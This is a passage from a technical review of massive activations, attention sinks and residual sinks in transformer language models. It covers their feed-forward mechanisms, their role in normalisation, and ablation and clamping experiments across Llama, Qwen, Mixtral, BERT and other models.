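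The sharp rise and long plateau are common but not universal. In Phi-2 and OPT, massive activations build up gradually over many layers. Owen and colleagues found several separate steps in the middle layers of Falcon-2-11B, and a last-layer spike in Gemma-7B with the BOS marker. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models, the largest values keep rising with depth, which Owen and colleagues suggest may be because these models normalise each block's output as well as its input. They measured all their depth profiles on one short text, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold", so the finer details may depend on the text.

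### How a feed-forward block writes a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out in detail how the step-up block of Llama 2 7B operates. Its SwiGLU feed-forward computation on a normalised vector $\tilde h$ is

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is a smooth function that returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and almost zero when it is large and negative. On 1,024 sentences of web text, SiLU hardly changed the direction or length of the vectors it received from carrier tokens. For these tokens it is therefore reasonable to leave SiLU out, and each output coordinate $k$ becomes a sum of products of two projections:

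$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\cdot\tilde h)(w_{\text{up}}^{(i)}\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^{\top}U_k\tilde h$$

Here $w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ and $w_{\text{up}}^{(i)}$ are rows of the two input matrices, and $U_k$ is a matrix that combines all the weights affecting coordinate $k$. The overall size of $U_k$ is exceptionally large for exactly the dimensions that hold massive activations, and only in the step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 3 8B, $U_k$ is similarly large for dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062.

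Two features of the weights make $U_k$ large. The output matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ has a few unusually large entries, and the corresponding gate and up rows point in nearly the same direction. An input that gives a large value in one projection therefore gives a large value in the other, and the block multiplies the two.

The symmetric part of $U_k$, which determines the result, has one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ far larger than the rest. Let $s$ be the corresponding unit eigenvector, and $\theta$ the angle between $s$ and $\tilde h$. RMSNorm without norm weights gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt d$, so

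$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda_k(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

The published derivation ends with $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which does not follow from the line before it and is presumably a misprint.

The formula explains why so few tokens have massive activations. If the vector's direction is random, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$ and the output is about $\lambda_k$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a perfectly aligned vector produces an output 4,096 times larger, so an eigenvalue of 0.62 would be enough to write 2,557 into the stream. With a cosine of 0.5, the eigenvalue would have to be about 2.5. A vector pointing the opposite way would have the same $\cos^2\theta$, but SiLU would return almost zero, so only one direction triggers the block.

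Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that all the outlier dimensions share nearly the same trigger direction $s$, so one well-aligned token activates all of them together, in a ratio that depends only on their eigenvalues. The LLaMA2-7B example fits this well, since its two values have a ratio of 1.69 at the larger carrier and 1.68 at the smaller one. The smaller carrier's values are about 0.31 times as large, which would follow if its cosine with $s$ were 0.5 and the larger carrier's were 0.9.

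Mixtral-8x7B fits less well. Its largest values in a short sentence are 7,100, 5,296, 1,015, 468 and 303. If all carriers had the first pair's ratio of 1.34, the value of 1,015 would have a partner of about 757 or 1,360, but neither appears. Perhaps the ratio varies because Mixtral sends different tokens through different feed-forward networks, whose eigenvalues can differ.

Massive activations do not require SwiGLU. Owen and colleagues found them in GPT-2, OPT, Phi-2 and Falcon, which use other feed-forward designs.

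### Why the first token triggers it

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models by placing it in first position. Depending on the model, 98.40% to 99.93% of tokens had massive activations there, including 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their random initial values. Tokens that had massive activations in first position rarely had them later in a text.

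According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block just multiplies its normalised vector by a matrix that is the same for every text. This matrix is the sum over heads of each head's value matrix multiplied by its output matrix. In their account, it turns the first token's vector towards the trigger direction $s$, and the step-up block then amplifies the result.

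A fixed matrix maps different inputs to different outputs, so it does not by itself guarantee a common direction. For nearly all of 32,000 embeddings to end up near $s$, the matrix must strongly favour that direction, and the embeddings must share some component that it amplifies. The exceptions are consistent with this, since embeddings that have barely changed in training would lack a shared learned component. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not report how strongly the matrix favours $s$.

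A similar explanation has been given for delimiters. The embeddings of full stops and line breaks point in nearly the same direction as the vector of norm weights in the early attention blocks, so their normalised vectors are unusually long. In many heads, such a token then attends mostly to itself, almost as a first token does.

This explains why delimiters in general have massive activations, but not why one full stop has them and another doesn't. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break has massive activations, even though later full stops have the same embedding. In Mistral-7B, a delimiter loses its massive activations when a BOS marker comes first. Earlier tokens with massive activations must therefore influence whether a later token develops them.

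### Nearly identical carrier tokens

In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of carrier tokens point in different directions before the step-up block, but their cosine similarities approach 1 after it. The near-constancy calculated for the model's example sentence therefore holds for carrier tokens more generally.

A key is a linear function of the normalised vector, so the carriers' keys are nearly constant as well. They vary along only one or two directions in this model's 128-dimensional head space. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a head has an attention sink if the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to these constant keys than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional t-SNE map of one head with a sink and one without, but t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably, so the map is only weak evidence about how close the keys and queries are.

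The attention scores are more direct evidence. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that many scores between ordinary tokens are negative from layer 3 onwards, just after the massive activations appear. Scores for the tokens that carry these activations tend to be slightly positive, so the softmax gives those tokens a large share of the attention.

### One emergence layer or several blocks

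In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues report that massive activations in Qwen3-4B first appear at layer 7, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. They attribute these activations to the combined effect of the feed-forward block and the RMSNorm just before it.

After RMSNorm, one token's vector can be longer than another's only if more of its content lies in dimensions with large norm weights. Up to layer 6, the first token's normalised vector is about as long as those of other tokens. At layer 7 it is much longer, and an unusually large share of its squared length comes from the dimensions with the largest norm weights. The feed-forward block then amplifies it. Shi, Wang and colleagues identify the feed-forward block as the main cause, with RMSNorm regulating the size of the result.

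The two accounts are compatible. Sun, Canziani and colleagues include the norm weights in the matrix $U_k$, so they do not treat RMSNorm as a separate cause. Even modest amplification in RMSNorm can greatly increase the block's output, because the block is roughly quadratic for an aligned token. Norm weights that double the length of the block's input would roughly quadruple its output.

The location also agrees, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the step-up block in the seventh layer of both Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Not every model has a single emergence layer, however. Qwen2.5 7B has step-up blocks in two neighbouring layers, and Falcon-2-11B has several steps.

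Shi, Wang and colleagues also give evidence that carriers are constant across texts. Qwen3-4B has no dedicated start marker, so its first token varies between inputs. But after layer 7, that token's vector has nearly the same length and direction for inputs from different tasks. The constancy therefore comes from the model's weights rather than a fixed input.

### Models that mix two kinds of attention

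Hybrid-attention models show more clearly which computations massive activations serve. These models use ordinary softmax attention (full attention) in only some layers and linear attention in the rest. Linear attention summarises the preceding text in a state of fixed size and does not give the tokens weights that sum to one. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied five linear-attention designs, each at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

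For the token that received the most attention on average, the largest activation peaked immediately before a full-attention layer. When one layer in every twelve used full attention, the activation reached its highest value in the preceding run of linear-attention layers at the last layer of that run in 99.4% to 100% of cases.

The residual stream tends to grow with depth regardless of sinks, so a maximum is likely at the end of a run of layers. Su and colleagues controlled for this by comparing sink tokens with other tokens, and found that the peaks were more prominent and better aligned at the sinks. They also trained models that each had a single full-attention layer at a different depth, and the peak moved with that layer.

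The outlier shrinks between peaks. Su and colleagues measured how large the sink token's largest activation remained between neighbouring peaks, as a percentage of the lower peak. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, it stayed at 7% to 27% with full attention in every twelfth layer, 27% to 60% in every sixth, and 78% to 93% in every third. As full attention becomes more frequent, the separate peaks merge into the long plateau seen in an ordinary transformer.

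Massive activations fade between full-attention layers, which suggests that their role is to prepare a token to act as an attention sink. If they were also needed to shrink a carrier token's content for every block, they should persist between those layers, because linear-attention and feed-forward blocks also read a normalised copy of the stream. The plateaus in models with more full attention are compatible with the narrower role, since removing an outlier has little benefit if it is needed again two layers later.

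Su and colleagues found the same arrangement in 12 released models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters. The positions of the peaks were much more consistent than their heights. The gates on Qwen3.5's attention outputs weaken the peaks without removing them.

Both measures are relative, so they would give the same results if all the activations were ten times smaller. A model can therefore show the pattern even if none of its activations passes the usual threshold of 100.

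### Residual sinks in four large models

Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. All four have residual sinks, but they differ in their other outliers:

| Model | Massive activations | Attention sinks | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes, above 1,000 in dimensions 1423 and 1806 | Strong | Yes, in dimension 1423 |
| Qwen3-Next | None prominent, maximum 38.5 | Weaker | Yes, in dimension 1572 |
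| GPT-OSS | None | None at real tokens | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Qwen3-Next has gates in its attention blocks, and GPT-OSS has learned sink parameters that take up attention in place of a real token. Both additions can do what an attention sink does. Residual sinks remain in both models, so they can't be a side effect of massive activations or of attention sinks at real tokens. This is the clearest observational reason to treat shrinkage at every token as a separate route.

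Qiu and colleagues present the residual sinks in heat maps that average over all layers. These averages don't distinguish a dimension that is moderately large throughout the network from one that is very large in a few layers. The difference matters for normalisation because the divisor in each block depends only on the values at that depth.

The ranking of dimensions also averages over tokens, so a massive activation at one token can raise a dimension's average. For example, a value of 2,000 at one token out of 100 adds 20. The heat maps show each token separately, and their vertical stripes confirm that the large values extend across most of the text.

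### Whether the two kinds share dimensions

In LLaMA2, massive activations and outlier features occur in separate dimensions, while in Qwen3-235B a massive activation and a residual sink share dimension 1423. These results come from different models and criteria, so they do not contradict each other.

Massive activations alone would rarely make a dimension an outlier feature, because they occur at far fewer than 6% of the tokens in a long text. The dimension must also be large at many ordinary tokens. The LLaMA2 result therefore means that dimensions such as 1415 and 2533 are not persistently large at ordinary tokens, while dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B is.

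In LLaMA2, a researcher can change the dimensions with massive activations without changing the outlier features. In Qwen3-235B, changing dimension 1423 at every token alters both the extreme value at the first token and the smaller values at the others, and either change could be the cause of any damage. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to choose which tokens to change as well as which dimensions.

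It is also unclear how much the outlier features of LLaMA2 affect scale. Ten features with a value of exactly 6 would shrink the rest of a 4,096-dimensional vector to 0.71 of its size if the rest had a root-mean-square value of 0.3, but only to 0.96 if that value were 1. The features' actual values may be higher than the threshold of 6, and the number of features does not determine their combined share of the norm.

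### Small norm weights

Qiu and colleagues cite the norm weights as evidence that residual sinks exist to rescale other dimensions. In one of their own baseline models, apparently a hybrid mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, dimension 304 is a residual sink. Most norm weights in this model are close to 1, but the weight for dimension 304 differs from 1 in every layer and falls as low as 0.004.

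A weight this small nearly eliminates the sink's own value. The model has 2,048 dimensions, so no coordinate can exceed about 45 after division, and a weight of 0.004 reduces that maximum to 0.18.

Two of their modified models show a related pattern, in which very small norm weights accompany large values inside the normalisation step and disappear when the model has a gate to do the rescaling. The first model has a learned multiplier for each dimension before RMSNorm, which lets a moderate activation act as a large one. Its largest reported multiplier is 7.19, in dimension 1326, where the norm weight is only 0.06. The second has a gate after each RMSNorm, and its norm weight furthest from 1 is 0.73.

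These observations fit a scaling role, but they could also have another explanation. A dimension might grow large for an unrelated reason, such as a quirk of the optimiser. Its value would still dominate the input to the next matrix, so training would likely suppress it with a small norm weight. The weight would then serve only to suppress the outlier, and the shrinkage of other dimensions would be a side effect for which the next matrix compensates. The gated model does not rule this out, because it has no large outliers to suppress.

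The small value vectors of attention sinks are ambiguous in the same way. A sink with a small value vector scales down the head's output, but a model would also need a small value vector to limit the effect of a token that received unwanted attention.

### How much the norm share varies

Qiu and colleagues use the norm share $r$ of a residual sink in their proof but do not report its distribution in any model. How $r$ varies across tokens and inputs is the most useful missing measurement, because without it nobody can tell whether residual sinks in released models perform fixed rescaling or gating.

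The published averages are compatible with both a constant sink and one that varies between tokens. In the illustrative model with 2,048 dimensions and a background of size 1, a sink of 38.5 at every token always scales the other dimensions by 0.76. A sink of 20 at half the tokens and 57 at the other half has the same average, but scales the other dimensions by 0.91 and 0.62 respectively. A heat map averaged over layers could look much the same in both cases if the variation at each token evened out across layers.

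The massive activations of LLaMA2 vary by only a few per cent between inputs, but no comparable figures exist for residual sinks.

A full measurement would also have to record whether $r$ changes because the sink changes or only because the background does, as it would with a constant inside RMSNorm. If the sink changes, the next step is to check whether it changes consistently, for example by growing before blocks that contribute little for a particular token. A consistent pattern could still be a by-product of some other computation, so it would need confirmation from experiments that alter the sink.

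The weights of Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 are public, and the measurement requires no training. It would involve recording the value in the sink dimension and the norm of the whole residual-stream vector for each token at the input to each block.

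## Ablating and clamping the outliers in trained models

Recording a model's activations shows where its outliers are. To test whether the model depends on them, researchers have changed the outliers in trained models, or the weights that write them, and measured how much worse the models become. Nearly all of these experiments target massive activations, so they provide evidence about shrinkage at the carrier token and about attention sinks, but little about residual sinks.

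### Zeroing and clamping massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in the residual stream once, just after the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and ran the remaining layers as usual. They either set the activations to zero or clamped them to their means over 100 text sequences. They then measured perplexity on three text datasets and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

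| Model | Intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Clamped to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Clamped to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

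Zeroing destroys both models, which then score slightly below the roughly 40% expected from random guessing on three tests with two options and two that usually have four. The smaller model is probably not much worse off than the larger one, despite its infinite perplexity, because the two accuracies are almost the same and perplexity is an exponential that can overflow.

As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and this did no harm. This shows that the models tolerate some changes at that layer, but removing a value of 0.2 hardly alters the vector. No control of comparable size to the massive activations is available, because nothing else in the vector is nearly as large.

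In LLaMA2-13B, the intervention changes only two numbers in the first token's vector, so it can worsen predictions at other tokens only through their attention to the first token. The lost shrinkage at the first token affects those predictions only if it changes that token's key and value.

### What clamping leaves in place

Clamping to the mean removes only the variation between texts. The outliers keep their usual size, so at the first token of LLaMA2-7B, RMSNorm still turns an ordinary activation of 0.2 into about 0.004. The vector's direction and the sink's key stay nearly the same. The models evidently don't depend on the few per cent of variation in the divisor that the clamp removes.

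The result supports the view of Sun, Chen and colleagues that massive activations act as constant bias terms, but it fits fixed rescaling equally well. It is also evidence against gating by these values, though limited evidence because there was little variation to remove. The small variation is itself a reason to doubt that these values act as a gate.

Gating through softmax is still possible, because the weight that a head gives to a sink also depends on the query. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) provides evidence that this weight varies. It compares the prompts that produced the strongest and weakest sinks in Pythia 410M, out of 20,000. Attention to the first token differed mostly in the middle and last layers. The massive activation appears at the same layer of this model whatever the input, so a constant outlier can support a sink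 whose strength varies.

Clamping the massive activations to other constants would show more about whether their size matters. Halving both of them in LLaMA2-7B, for example, would leave their normalised values at about 55 and −33 but roughly double the ordinary values passed to the next block. An activation of 0.2 would come out at 0.009 instead of 0.004. If the model still performed well, its performance would not depend on the exact amount of shrinkage.

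### Zeroing a single weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed a weight that produces the outlier, instead of the outlier itself. In Llama-7B, this "super weight" is one entry of $W_{\text{down}}$, the output matrix of an early feed-forward block. They measured average accuracy on seven tests after removing the super weight, and compared it with the average after removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

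| Llama-7B | Accuracy | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.11% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211 | 764 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 | 476 |

This control is stronger than the one with median-sized activations because it removes far more than the intervention it checks. The model still works without thousands of other large weights but fails without this one.

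In the last condition, Yu and colleagues restore the massive activation at the layer where it first appears. By their estimate, this recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because two of the seven restored scores, for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the unchanged model's to the second decimal place, which may be a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%.

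Yu and colleagues infer that the super weight doesn't act through the massive activation alone. The weight writes to the same dimension at every token, so removing it could also harm ordinary tokens directly. Alternatively, the restoration may have been incomplete. If Llama-7B resembles LLaMA2-7B, a full stop can also carry massive activations, and restoring one value would leave the full stop without them.

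Removing the super weight reduced the massive activation in Llama-7B by 75%, which may not be enough to undo the shrinkage. LLaMA2-7B can serve as an illustration, although the 75% figure comes from a different model. Its super weight writes to dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions with massive activations. If removing the weight reduced that activation by 75% and left the other one intact, the first token's root-mean-square size would fall from 46 to either 40 or 26, depending on which of the two values is in dimension 2533. Ordinary content would still be tiny after normalisation, but the vector would have turned by 22 or 37 degrees, respectively. If the model then collapsed, the changed direction would be a more likely cause than the loss of shrinkage.

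Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that some amplification slightly improves accuracy, raising Llama-7B's average from 70.1% to 70.5%. A larger outlier shrinks the rest of its vector further, so the model tolerates at least somewhat more shrinkage at the carrier than it learned in training.

The damaged models shift probability towards common words. In Llama-7B, removing the super weight roughly doubles the probability of "the" and multiplies the probability of a full stop by five and of a comma by ten. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. One would expect a model that can no longer use the context to fall back on frequent words, so this shift fits damage to attention.

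### Keeping only the rows that write the outlier

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh zeroed rows of the other two matrices in the feed-forward block, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. They gave each model the BOS token, found the five largest values in the block's intermediate vector, and identified the rows of both matrices that produce them. They then zeroed either these rows or all the others, in that layer only.

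| Model | Layer | Condition | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 of 32 | Unchanged | 5.75 | 73.0% |
| | | Five rows zeroed | 104.57 | 39.4% |
| | | Only five rows kept | 10.15 | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 80 | Unchanged | 2.68 | 80.1% |
| | | Five rows zeroed | 11,136 | 38.9% |
| | | Only five rows kept | 3.47 | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 of 126 | Unchanged | 1.41 | 81.3% |
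| | | Five rows zeroed | 1,786 | 38.1% |
| | | Only five rows kept | 2.47 | 76.4% |

The first intervention agrees with the earlier ablations and extends them to a much larger model. The second is more unusual because it tests whether the outlier is sufficient. Llama-3-8B keeps nearly all its accuracy when this block can do almost nothing except write massive activations. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping one row of each matrix brings accuracy close to the original level, while models with 70 billion or more need about 30 rows.

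Keeping the rows preserves much more of the model's performance than restoring the massive activation did in Llama-7B. The kept rows can still respond at any token and write to every dimension, so they also supply a second carrier and the other outlier dimension. This suggests that Yu and colleagues saw poor recovery because their restoration was incomplete, although the two studies used different models.

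In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues removed components from the layer of Qwen3-4B where massive activations emerge. When they removed the feed-forward block, large activations still appeared in the middle layers but then faded. The activations persisted but were much smaller when they removed the RMSNorm before that block.

### Models that tolerate removal

Some models still work after such ablations. Mixtral-8x7B sends each token through two of eight feed-forward networks per layer. Oh, Shin and Oh zeroed rows only in the network with by far the highest routing probability for the BOS token. Zeroing 50 rows lowered accuracy considerably, but the model did not collapse, possibly because Mixtral's delimiters also carry massive activations and some of them may pass through other networks, which the ablation did not touch. In the Phi-3 family, robustness depends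 on model size. Oh, Shin and Oh point out that Phi-3, unlike Llama, was trained with dropout (randomly switching off values during training) on the outputs of both attention and feed-forward blocks.

Owen and colleagues also report cases in which suppressing massive activations does little harm, so suppression doesn't always cause the collapse seen in the Llama models.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), a replication covering ten models, confirms that super weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. It also finds that zeroing the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it has no effect, but these two models may not be further exceptions. The paper selected their weights by magnitude, and Yu and colleagues, who locate super weights by looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of $W_{\text{down}}$, had already shown that a super weight need not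 be the largest. The harmless ablations may therefore have missed the weights that write the massive activations.

Yu and colleagues note that OLMo's LayerNorm has no learned weights. The OLMo results therefore also show that a model can depend heavily on an outlier even when no small norm weights scale down the outlier's own value.

### BERT and recovery through fine-tuning

The oldest of these experiments is the closest to an ablation of residual sinks. Kovaleva and colleagues found outlier dimensions in BERT that have abnormal values at most tokens, so removing them changes almost every token rather than one or two carrier tokens. They removed each dimension by zeroing its weight and shift in the output LayerNorm of every layer. The table shows the average prediction error (cross-entropy) on masked words.

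| Model | Unchanged | All outlier dimensions zeroed | Equal number of random dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

If these errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, RoBERTa's perplexity rises from about 7 to about 2,600. Changing only 48 numbers causes this increase. The results for the random controls are averages across 1,000 selections.

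It is hard to tell how much of this damage is due to scale, because the ablation removes both the outlier's own value and its shrinking effect on the other coordinates. BERT is a post-norm model, so zeroing these weights removes the outlier after LayerNorm has included it in the divisor. The next block therefore receives the other coordinates at their usual size, without the outlier. The following LayerNorm then computes its divisor from a vector that lacks the outlier, which makes the other coordinates larger than usual.

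Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether BERT-base could adapt to losing its two outlier dimensions. Zeroing both after fine-tuning lowered its score by 44.1 points on a sentence-similarity test, 32.3 on judging grammaticality and 27.9 on inference between sentences. Zeroing them before fine-tuning lowered the scores by only 1.6, 2.9 and 1.4 points, so four passes through the training data were enough for the remaining weights to compensate.

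A collapse after ablation therefore shows that a trained model relies on its outliers, not that a network needs them. The other weights were trained alongside the outliers and can't adjust when the outliers are suddenly removed. Oh, Shin and Oh try to reduce this reliance during fine-tuning by randomly dropping the rows that write massive activations, often at first and then less and less. They report generally better performance.

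### Effects on sinks and compression

Perplexity after an ablation doesn't reveal what has gone wrong inside the model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues looked at this more directly, by measuring attention sinks and the compression of token vectors in the middle layers. To define compression, they stack the vectors of all tokens into a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy is

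$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

A low entropy means that a few directions dominate. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $c = M/R$. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

$$p_1 \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. The proof projects every vector onto the direction of the first token. The sum of the squared projections is $M + \alpha R$, and the largest squared singular value can't be smaller than that.

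They also derive an upper limit on the entropy. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, where the first token accounts for 96% of the total squared length, that limit is 0.44. By comparison, 1,000 equally important directions would give an entropy of 6.9. In Pythia 410M, bounds of this kind nearly equal the measured values in the middle layers.

One experiment tested the causal link by removing the feed-forward block's output at the BOS token in the layers where massive activations emerge, while leaving the attention block's output in place. In Llama 3 8B, removing it in the first layer kept the BOS vector within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The sink ratio, with a threshold of 0.3, fell to zero from between 0.85 and 1.

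Oh, Shin and Oh locate the weights that write Llama-3-8B's massive activations in the second layer. Removing the first layer's output presumably changed the BOS vector enough that the second layer no longer responded to it. Other models needed removals at more than one layer: layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2 7B, and layers 0 and 5 to 7 in Pythia 410M. Removing only one stage partly reduced compression.

The entropy had to rise, because shortening a dominant vector gives the other directions more relative weight. Testing whether the vectors of ordinary tokens are compressed would require computing the entropy without the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observe that simple classifiers work best on the middle layers, and suggest that models use massive activations to compress information. But the length of the BOS vector can't directly compress the other vectors.

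The loss of sinks is more informative because it does not follow from the theorem. It supports the view that massive activations produce the sink's key, but sinks are less closely linked to massive activations than entropy is. Layer-to-layer changes in the BOS vector's length correlate with changes in entropy at −0.9 and with changes in the sink ratio at 0.58. In some models, the ablation removed the compression but the sinks persisted. Progressively lowering a cap on the largest BOS activation in Pythia 410M generally raised the entropy and weakened the sinks, though the effect on sinks was less predictable.

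They found massive activations and sinks at the BOS token in GPT-OSS-20B, while Qiu and colleagues found neither in GPT-OSS. The model's learned sink parameters may not always fully replace a sink at a real token. They also found that token vectors in Gemma 7B are already long at the input, and that the BOS vector becomes dominant because the others shrink. A large gap in length between token vectors can therefore arise without a block that writes an outlier.

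*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) describes the BOS vector using a subspace instead of individual dimensions. In Shi, Wang and colleagues' summary, the model writes the BOS token's content into a "dark subspace", where it remains stable across layers. If a sink depends on many dimensions together, zeroing one or two coordinates removes only part of what sustains it.

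### Three changes at once

Zeroing a massive activation in the residual stream changes three things. The vector becomes much shorter, so RMSNorm stops shrinking the token's ordinary content. The vector points in a completely different direction. The token's key, which depends on that direction, no longer attracts attention in the same way. If the model's performance then collapses, any of these changes could be the cause, so the collapse can't show that the model needs the outlier to control scale.

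Two versions of the ablation would help separate the changes. The first zeroes the outliers and lets each RMSNorm compute a new divisor. The second also zeroes them but has every RMSNorm use the divisor from an unmodified run. The table gives calculated values, not experimental results, for the first token of LLaMA2-7B, with norm weights of 1 and an assumed background size of 0.3.

| First token | Divisor | An ordinary 0.2 becomes | Root-mean-square size of the normalised vector |
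|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Outliers zeroed, new divisor | 0.3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Outliers zeroed, old divisor | 46 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

When normalisation recomputes its divisor, the first token's ordinary content grows about 150-fold, so its key and value now depend on which word comes first. Heads that relied on the sink must spread their attention over other tokens, and any head that still attends to the first token copies that word's content into the rest of the text. The ablations of LLaMA2, Llama-7B and the Llama-3 models all work this way, since they change the stream or the weights and let normalisation adjust.

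With the old divisor, the first token's normalised vector is nearly zero, and so are its key and value. Its attention score is therefore close to zero for every query. The sink may still persist, because many scores between ordinary tokens in LLaMA2-7B are negative. If 1,000 other tokens have scores of −6, a sink with a score of 2 receives 75% of the weight, and one with a score of 0 still receives 29%. The head's output would be larger than usual, but the first token would add almost nothing to it.

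The ordinary content is equally small in the second version and the unchanged model, so comparing them isolates the outliers' own contribution, including the sink's usual key. If the second version did little harm, shrinking the first token's ordinary content would be enough for the model to work, whereas a collapse would mean that the model also needs what the outliers contribute.

Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of scale, because their normalised vectors point in exactly the same direction and differ only in length. Any extra damage with the new divisor would come from the ordinary content being scaled back up.

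Neither comparison tests whether shrinkage matters while the sink keeps its key. An experiment could test this by leaving the normalised outliers at 55 and −33 and enlarging only the ordinary content, from 0.004 to 0.67 for a typical value. If this change harmed the model, that would be the clearest sign that the model depends on the shrinkage at the carrier.

### Masking the normalised vector

WeMask, a published method from Shi, Wang and colleagues, may come close to the version with the old divisor. Starting at the layer where massive activations emerge, it takes the first token's input to the attention block and sets the dimensions with the largest norm weights to zero. The mask appears to act after RMSNorm, which would leave the divisor unchanged, though the paper doesn't state the mask's position outright.

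They compared WeMask with masking random dimensions and with masking the dimensions that have the largest activations, all in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without further training:

| Masked dimensions | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30% | 86.69% | 65.15% |
| Largest norm weights (WeMask) | 81.03% | 87.54% | 64.63% |
| Random | 56.02% | 57.52% | 53.67% |
| Largest activations | 49.24% | 29.10% | 51.14% |

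Masking the largest activations reduces the model's performance to chance or near it. If the mask does act after RMSNorm, the first token's ordinary content stayed small throughout and the model still failed. Keeping that content small would then not be enough for the model to work, and attention would depend on the outliers themselves, probably for the sink's key. The mask also removed many other dimensions, between 10% and 50% of the total depending on the test. Their values should be close to zero after normalisation, so removing them is unlikely to explain the collapse.

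WeMask has only a small effect. At a masking rate of 10%, average accuracy on five tests rises from 64.43% to 64.91%, and even at 70% it is 64.63%. The StrategyQA result is ambiguous because the paper gives the unmasked score as 65.15% in one place and 64.15% in another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same method without further training slightly lowers all five scores. Shi, Wang and colleagues describe WeMask as suppressing dominant dimensions, but it probably leaves most of the massive activations in place, since it barely changes the model's performance and the model collapses when the largest activations are masked. This would make sense if the dimensions of the massive activations have small norm weights in these layers. WeMask weakens the attention sink but does not remove it.

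At a masking rate of 100%, the attention blocks receive nothing from the first token, and average accuracy falls to 37.89%. When Shi, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with this mask, accuracy reached 62.24%, about two points below ordinary fine-tuning. A token with a key and value of zero can still absorb attention if the model learns to give the other tokens negative scores. The fine-tuned model may have learned to use the first token this way, keeping a sink even though no massive activation reaches the attention blocks.

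## Experiments that hold the normalisation factor fixed

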